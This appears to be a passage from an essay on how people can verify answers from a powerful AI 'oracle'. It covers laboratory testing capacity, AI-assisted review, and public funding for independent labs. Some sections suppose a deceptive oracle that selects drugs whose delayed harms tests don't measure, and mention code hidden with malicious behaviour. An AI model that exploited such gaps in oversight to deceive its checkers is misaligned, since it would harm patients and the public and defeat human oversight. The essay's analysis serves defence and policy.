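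Checking capacity limits how many answers people can use, but this may matter much less than it sounds because people may also need only a few. For a hospital looking for one good drug for liver fibrosis, testing 40 candidates a week may be plenty. If 100 of the 10,000 questions account for 80% of the potential benefit, a laboratory that tested only the answers to those questions would obtain most of the benefit while leaving the other 99% of answers unused.

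Asking fewer questions works best when people know beforehand which answers are valuable. The most valuable answers may also take the longest to check. A new drug needs trials in patients however few questions the hospital asks, and being able to run 40 organoid tests a week in a laboratory doesn't shorten those trials.

### Help from weaker AI

People may be able to judge more answers by reading them if another AI helps. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike describes a language model that writes an entire code base. People would struggle to find all the subtle bugs, but if a second model pointed to a possible bug, they could more easily decide whether it was real. The helper doesn't have to be as capable as the oracle, and people don't have to trust it, as long as they can confirm what it finds.

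In the earlier example, an assistant that caught half of the harmful answers would reduce the chance of at least one serious harm from 99% to about 92%. It would have to catch 99% of them to reduce the chance to 5%. Its misses would also have to be largely unrelated to the oracle's errors.

The method suits code better than biology, where the reason a proposal fails may not appear in its text. An assistant could still suggest which experiment would best expose a problem, so laboratories would need fewer tests, though they would still have to run some.

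### Whether checking is easier than producing

Leike's example relies on the idea that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of factoring the product of two 1,000-digit primes. This is practically impossible, but anyone who has the primes can check them in a split second by multiplying them. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, mentions sudoku puzzles and a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to write but anyone can quickly try out.

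The alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes that checking a solution is generally easier than producing one. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he argues that this intuition comes from a class of mathematical problems called NP. These are, roughly, the problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it is unsurprising that checking is easier for them. His counterexample is that anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but no method can determine for every possible program whether it will stop.

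One reply is that people can refuse answers that are hard to check. For example, a customer who wants a program that stops can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop. Another part of the reply is that people find it easier to review papers than to write them, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit.

Defenders of the post answer that reviewers and investigators don't have to catch everything, and that checking becomes much harder when someone is trying to hide a problem. A person who writes secure software can stick to methods they understand, but a person who checks someone else's has to look for every way it might fail. The critic accepts this, but thinks AI systems can help search for weaknesses, and that a real weakness is usually easy to confirm once found. The critic found that laypeople could fairly quickly recognize the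 attacks in entries from a contest for code with hidden malicious behaviour, once someone pointed them out. Another commenter objects that people can keep finding and fixing problems without knowing when none are left.

In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth traces much of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, to how easy it is to check solutions. By Wentworth's account, Christiano thinks checking is generally easy and therefore expects that people can delegate AI safety research to AI. Wentworth thinks people often don't know what to look for. He says most of the goods in his house have flaws he didn't notice when he bought them. Someone may use a badly positioned chair and screen for hours before their neck hurts, and even then may not realize why.

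Some readers consider this a misleading account of Christiano's position. One commenter on Wentworth's post points out that "checking is easier than producing" doesn't mean "checking is easy". A buyer may miss a flaw in a chair and still find it far easier to judge chairs than to build a better one. Wentworth responds that a single property can make delegation fail if people's survival depends on that property and they can't easily check it.

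The two sides are partly making different comparisons, and the capacity argument depends on a third, between how fast an AI proposes answers and how fast laboratories can test them. Suppose a team would need ten years to invent a drug that a laboratory could test in one week. Checking is then more than 500 times faster than inventing, so the team should gladly delegate the invention. But if an oracle proposes 1,000 drugs a week, the laboratory can't test them all. Christiano could therefore be right about delegation even if there is a shortage of tests.

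Wentworth's objection applies more directly to the third step, that people can use an empirical check to find out whether an answer is wrong or deceptive. If checks miss properties nobody thought to measure, more checking capacity won't by itself make the oracle safe to use.

### What a passed test leaves open

When a drug passes a test, people learn that it did what they measured under the conditions they used. Peltz's organoid test can show that a drug reduces scarring over several weeks, but not that it won't damage the heart after several years. A commenter on Wentworth's later post lists hydrogenated vegetable oil among technologies whose problems people discovered only after widespread use.

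Deception could make this gap much more dangerous. Suppose one in 1,000 drugs that pass a test have a serious delayed side effect. If the oracle is honest and can't recognize those drugs, about one in 1,000 of the drugs it proposes that pass will have the side effect. If it can recognize them and intends harm, all of them could. The test's past record with ordinary drugs would then be a poor guide to how reliable it is for the oracle's drugs.

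The counterfactual oracle would have no incentive to select harmful drugs if its assumptions hold, but it would also have no incentive to mention side effects that the test doesn't measure. For example, an oracle rewarded for predicting scarring after three weeks would get no reward for warning about heart damage after three years. People would have to ask about heart damage separately and be prepared to wait three years for the result.

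Answers that are safe individually may also be dangerous together. Armstrong and O'Rourke raise this problem with messages that several oracles send in pieces, and it could arise with drugs or chemicals that interact. A set of 5,000 answers contains about 12.5 million pairs, so even a laboratory that had tested every answer individually could test only a tiny fraction of the combinations.

These gaps make an empirical check weaker than the argument assumes. People need to test many answers about the physical world before they can safely rely on them, but testing may not be enough. The number of these answers that laboratories can check is then at most an upper limit on the number people can safely use, and people may need to stay well below that limit until they have watched for delayed effects.

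### Users who skip the checks

The capacity argument is about how many answers people can use safely, and they may use more than that. An organization that can test 40 answers a week can still ask for 1,000 and act on all of them. Doing so may even be in its interest if other people would bear most of the harm.

Each user's risk can also look acceptable when the combined risk isn't. Suppose 50 organizations each act on 100 unchecked answers, and each answer carries the same 1 in 1,000 risk as before. Each organization has less than a 10% chance of causing serious harm. Together they act on 5,000 answers, and the chance that at least one causes serious harm is again about 99%.

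The counterfactual oracle offers some protection against skipped tests, because an oracle that learns or predicts that its operators won't test the erased answers no longer has an incentive to answer well. But once the operators have run the 100 experiments, the design doesn't stop them from acting on the other 9,900 answers in ways that the experiments didn't cover. For example, they could give a drug to patients when the oracle had predicted only its effect on organoids.

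## Building independent capacity to check AI answers

An organization is less likely to skip a test that takes a week than one that takes six months. Governments and AI developers have begun to pay for more laboratory capacity, mainly to speed up science. This capacity could also make AI answers safer to use, but how much depends partly on who controls it.

Shared automated laboratories run experiments for outside researchers, who send their instructions over the internet. These laboratories suit large numbers of candidates that need the same kind of test. Bench time at public facilities helps with candidates that need rare equipment, such as the neutron sources that could settle some disputes about the A-Lab's materials. A funder can also pay a second laboratory to repeat a reported experiment.

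Shared records of failed experiments can rule out some candidates without new laboratory work, but only if they contain enough detail. Ding describes an antibody variant that shows no sign of binding to its target. The variant may bind weakly, or the cells may have made too little of it to detect. Someone who reads only the word "failed" can't tell which. Ding therefore wants databases to keep the conditions, procedures and original measurements of every experiment. Old records can also yield new findings. Ding cites a group that searched about 22,000 stored mass-spectrometry records for reactions nobody had noticed and confirmed some of them by experiment.

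### The US network of cloud laboratories

In July 2025, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $100 million programme to link automated laboratories that researchers could use remotely. NSF's *Test Bed* (2025), the call for proposals, offered up to $20 million each to no more than six laboratories over four years. The programme had grown by July 2026, when NSF awarded $380 million to 20 teams. The Astera Institute, a philanthropy, added more than $20 million, partly to get data and results published quickly.

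Most of this money will expand laboratories that already exist. The 2025 call was open only to applicants with their own instruments and did not fund buildings. Boston University will use its $20 million to upgrade a laboratory it set up in 2018, which ran 6,000 COVID tests a day during the pandemic (Boston University, 2026). Georgia Tech received $18.1 million and expects to serve more than 400 researchers from 150 organizations, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia Tech to lead $18.1M AI-powered national research lab* (2026).

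Outside researchers may have to wait for access. The original plan required each laboratory to bring in new users by the third and fourth years, or earlier if its equipment was ready. Black Engineer's *NSF Launches Major STEM Initiatives* reports that NSF also expects to spend up to $75 million over five years on new instruments for the network.

### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a much larger programme to apply AI to science. The Department of Energy leads it, and many of the department's 17 national laboratories have equipment that no university could afford. Twenty federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026), but the mission's goals also include designing weapons components and searching decades of space data.

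Only part of the US Department of Energy's own spending pays for experiments. It awarded its first $320 million for the Genesis Mission in December 2025. insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025) lists 14 projects on robotics, automated laboratories and control of large experiments, alongside a data platform and a group building AI models. According to a breakdown by Strategic Partnerships, $30 million goes to research at user facilities, large public instruments that outside scientists can apply to use.

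In July 2026, the department chose 278 projects in a funding round worth $293 million. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*. Another $159 million went to 12 larger projects in October. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026) describes mostly computing work, such as simulating a fusion device, though one project will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold.

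Industry mainly helps increase the supply of candidates. By July 2026, industry partners had committed more than $800 million. The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) describes these commitments as computing, AI models, cloud services, expertise, research partnerships and direct funding. The industry total later reached $2.5 billion. Computing power and AI models help scientists generate and rank candidates, but laboratories still need money to run the experiments.

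The programme's future budget is uncertain. Its director, Darío Gil, told FedScoop that "we are limited by funding" (*1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*). Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request to give the department's AI and quantum office $1.2 billion. A Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work, but a year after the programme's launch Congress had not passed a budget for 2027.

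### UK plans and Google DeepMind's laboratories

The UK government has asked for ideas on automated laboratories, and the country already has the £81 million Materials Innovation Factory. The UK's research agency, ARIA, funds AI systems that form hypotheses and run experiments to test them. After receiving 245 applications, ARIA doubled the budget from £3 million to £6 million and chose 12 projects, according to its *AI Scientist* (2026).

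Google DeepMind also planned to open its first automated laboratory in the UK in 2026, under a partnership with the government. *Google DeepMind partners with U.K. for its first automated lab* (Rock-Torcivia, 2025) reports that the laboratory will look for new superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance. When the company announced the laboratory, it had not disclosed the budget or team size, according to Invezz's *Google DeepMind expands UK science push with new AI research lab* (2025).

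Google DeepMind already has a laboratory at the Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical research centre in London. *The Francis Crick Institute and DeepMind join forces to apply machine learning* (Denyer, 2022) announced the plan, which covered protein design and genomics, in July 2022. The company says it also gives independent scientists access to Co-Scientist and money to test the resulting hypotheses, but its essay doesn't give the amount.

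### What makes a check independent

A laboratory's owner hires the staff and can stop an experiment, but whoever funds the laboratory has influence too. Staff who need another contract from an AI developer have a reason not to disappoint it, even if the developer never asks for a favourable result.

The choice of which answers to test matters as much. If the developer chooses, it can pick the answers it is surest of, and the laboratory will learn little about the rest, even if it reports its results honestly. Outsiders also need the raw data, since a laboratory can run an experiment properly but misread the result, as critics say the A-Lab did.

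Finally, the laboratory must be free to publish negative results. Suppose a developer hires ten laboratories to test a useless drug, and each test has a 5% chance of passing it by mistake. The chance that at least one laboratory reports a success is 40%. If the developer can block the other reports, readers will see only what looks like independent confirmation.

The table compares the main programmes on ownership, funding and choice of tests.

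| Programme | Who controls the laboratory | Who pays | Who chooses the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF network | The host institution | NSF, with some philanthropy | Host teams and the outside users they select |
| Genesis Mission projects | National laboratories, universities and some companies | Department of Energy, with help from industry | Project teams the department selects |
| ARIA's AI Scientist projects | The project teams or their partners | UK government | The AI systems and their developers |
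| Google DeepMind at the Crick | Google DeepMind | Mainly Google DeepMind, presumably | Google DeepMind |
| Google DeepMind's funding for outside tests | The outside scientists | Google DeepMind | Scientists the company funds |

The NSF network has the best claim to independence. Its 2025 plan required the laboratories to share all their data with one another from the start, including instrument calibrations, and to produce reports detailed enough for an audit. But sharing data within the network doesn't make it public. Astera will work with only some of the teams on open data, and companies that use the network may want to keep their failures private.

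Public ownership doesn't make every test independent either. Douglas Densmore, who leads the Boston laboratory, co-founded the biotechnology company Asimov. The company will set up protein production in the laboratory, test computer-designed proteins there and use the results to improve its models (Asimov, 2026). This is a sensible way to develop a model, but a second laboratory would have to repeat the tests to replicate the results independently. The network's common standards should make that easier, but if a shared protocol is flawed, both laboratories could make the same mistake.

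Google DeepMind's laboratory at the Crick increases the number of candidates the company can test, but the Crick's reputation doesn't make the company's own tests independent. Tests run by outside scientists with the company's funding are closer to independent. Peltz had a similar arrangement for the liver experiments. He ran the tests, and Google paid a small part of the cost. The company could make such tests more independent by giving the money to an outside body that chose which AI answers to test and which laboratories would test them, and that guaranteed publication of the results.

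ARIA's projects are publicly funded, but the same project often both proposes answers and checks them, because ARIA wanted systems that handle everything from the hypothesis to the written report. These projects can show how well such a system works, but someone else would have to confirm its discoveries.

### What two replication projects cost

In 2013, the Center for Open Science, a US nonprofit, and Science Exchange, a marketplace for contract laboratories, began the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology. They aimed to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers but completed only 50, from 23 papers, according to *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021). The project took eight years and cost about $2 million, according to *Nature*. That is roughly $40,000 for each completed experiment.

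Those 50 experiments tested 158 effects. The team could apply five yes-or-no measures of success to 112 of them, and 51 of these (46%) succeeded on at least three. A failure doesn't prove that the original result was wrong, since the second laboratory may have used slightly different cells or made a mistake.

Much of the delay came before anyone started an experiment. None of the 193 experiments could be repeated from its published description alone, so the team had to ask the original researchers for help. For about a third of the experiments, those researchers didn't reply or gave no useful help. Checks of AI answers could avoid some of this work, because a new candidate has no earlier experiment to reconstruct and an automated laboratory can save its exact instructions for later use.

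The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, which involved more than 50 research teams, planned to repeat between 60 and 100 biomedical experiments in three laboratories each and report the results in 2021. The results appeared in 2025 and covered 97 valid replications of 47 experiments, about half the planned minimum of 180 replications. Between 15% and 45% of the experiments replicated, depending on the measure of success. The Serrapilheira Institute, a private Brazilian funder, reportedly provided about 1 million reais, or roughly $300,000 at the time. That figure probably excludes much of the participating scientists' labour.

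Testing a random sample of 300 AI answers at $40,000 each would cost $12 million, more than half the budget of one NSF laboratory. If NSF spent its whole $95 million a year on such tests, it could check about 2,400 answers a year, less than 5% of what an AI would produce in that time at 1,000 a week. Robots should make standard tests far cheaper than this, so the cancer project's costs are a better guide to one-off experiments, which are the hardest to automate.

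### The case for treating this as a safety priority

More capacity reduces the reward for skipping checks. In the earlier example, where the AI is right 90% of the time, cutting the wait from 26 weeks to six would lower the smallest loss that justifies a test from 300 to 100.

Building capacity helps less when other people bear most of the harm. For an organization that bears only a fifth of the loss, the threshold would fall from 1,500 to 500, which is still five times the best level for society. Capacity would therefore work best alongside rules that make organizations pay for the damage their untested answers cause.

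Catalini and colleagues come closest to making this argument. They want governments to treat the means of verification as a public good and to adopt liability rules, so that reckless companies don't outcompete careful ones. But they write about AI throughout the economy and focus mostly on the time of human experts.

Most other advocates cite scientific progress or national competitiveness. *Scaling Materials Discovery with Self-Driving Labs* (2025), from the think tank Institute for Progress, proposed an $80 million programme at the Department of Energy and warned that the US was falling behind countries such as Canada, where public and private funders had put more than $500 million into self-driving laboratories. Google DeepMind wants governments to rent out bench space and build shared capacity. The company would benefit, because its products generate many of the ideas that need testing.

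Republic of Science's *Science Infrastructure in the Age of AI* explains why companies may build too little scientific infrastructure. A large scientific instrument costs a lot to build and little to run, and a single university or company would leave it idle much of the time. The essay calls such an instrument a club good, which means many members can share it and the owner can exclude everyone else. A government that pays for one doesn't have to guess which hypothesis is right, because the instrument can test many.

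However, an owner that can exclude people can also charge them, and contract laboratories already sell tests this way. Public funding is easier to justify for published results, which anyone can use without paying. Suppose 50 laboratories are each about to spend $10,000 following up a claim that has a 50% chance of being wrong. A $40,000 replication that gave a reliable answer would save them $250,000 in total, on average. But each laboratory would save only $5,000, so no single laboratory would pay for the replication.

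### Risks of building more laboratories

Laboratories that check AI answers also produce data for training better AI. NSF lists advances in AI systems among the benefits of its network, and Asimov's project is partly meant to improve the company's models. If the new models propose candidates faster than the expanding laboratories can test them, the backlog could grow.

A funder could limit this by keeping some results out of training data, but that conflicts with publishing failures and raw data so that outsiders can find errors. For most drugs and materials, publishing is probably the better choice. The case for secrecy is stronger when the results would help someone make a weapon.

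A remote laboratory could also make something dangerous for a user its staff never meet. NSF's 2025 plan required monitoring, secure access and compliance with federal policies on research that could cause a pandemic. Boston University wants its system to check that a proposed experiment meets safety guidelines before the user can order it. Such checks could miss a dangerous project split among several laboratories, because each would receive only a harmless part. The network will let experiments move from one laboratory to another, so its members would need to compare orders as well as results.

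Some kinds of checking carry less of this risk, because a laboratory that only measures samples or re-examines data doesn't have to make new organisms or chemicals. But a laboratory that can't make a candidate must rely on someone else to supply a sample to check.

New capacity may also attract more candidates. If a laboratory doubles its capacity from 40 to 80 tests a week and its users respond by submitting 2,000 candidates a week instead of 1,000, it will still test only 4% of them. It will check twice as many answers, which is a gain if people don't use the untested ones. If they do, the number of unchecked answers in use could double too.

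A laboratory could protect its most important work by reserving some tests for a random sample of AI answers and for answers that someone is about to use. The sample wouldn't have to grow with the backlog, but high-stakes answers would still need individual tests.

Someone would have to decide which candidates get the remaining tests. Astronomers and particle physicists already have more ideas than their telescopes and accelerators can test, and Republic of Science describes how each field periodically agrees on which instruments to build next. A committee that meets every few years could set the rules for dividing the laboratory's time, though it couldn't review 1,000 candidates a week.

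### More tests or better ones

Money might do more good spent on better tests than on replication. In Scannell and Bosley's model, a modest improvement in how well a test predicts the real outcome can be worth as much as screening a hundred times as many compounds. Replication doesn't provide that improvement, because it repeats the same test.

The argument for public funding applies at least as well to better tests. As Scannell points out, a company can't easily profit from a disease model that its competitors can also learn from. Several shared laboratories could, for example, grow different kinds of liver tissue and test the same drugs on all of them, including drugs that have already succeeded or failed in patients. The results would show which tissue best predicts those outcomes, so later tests could use it.
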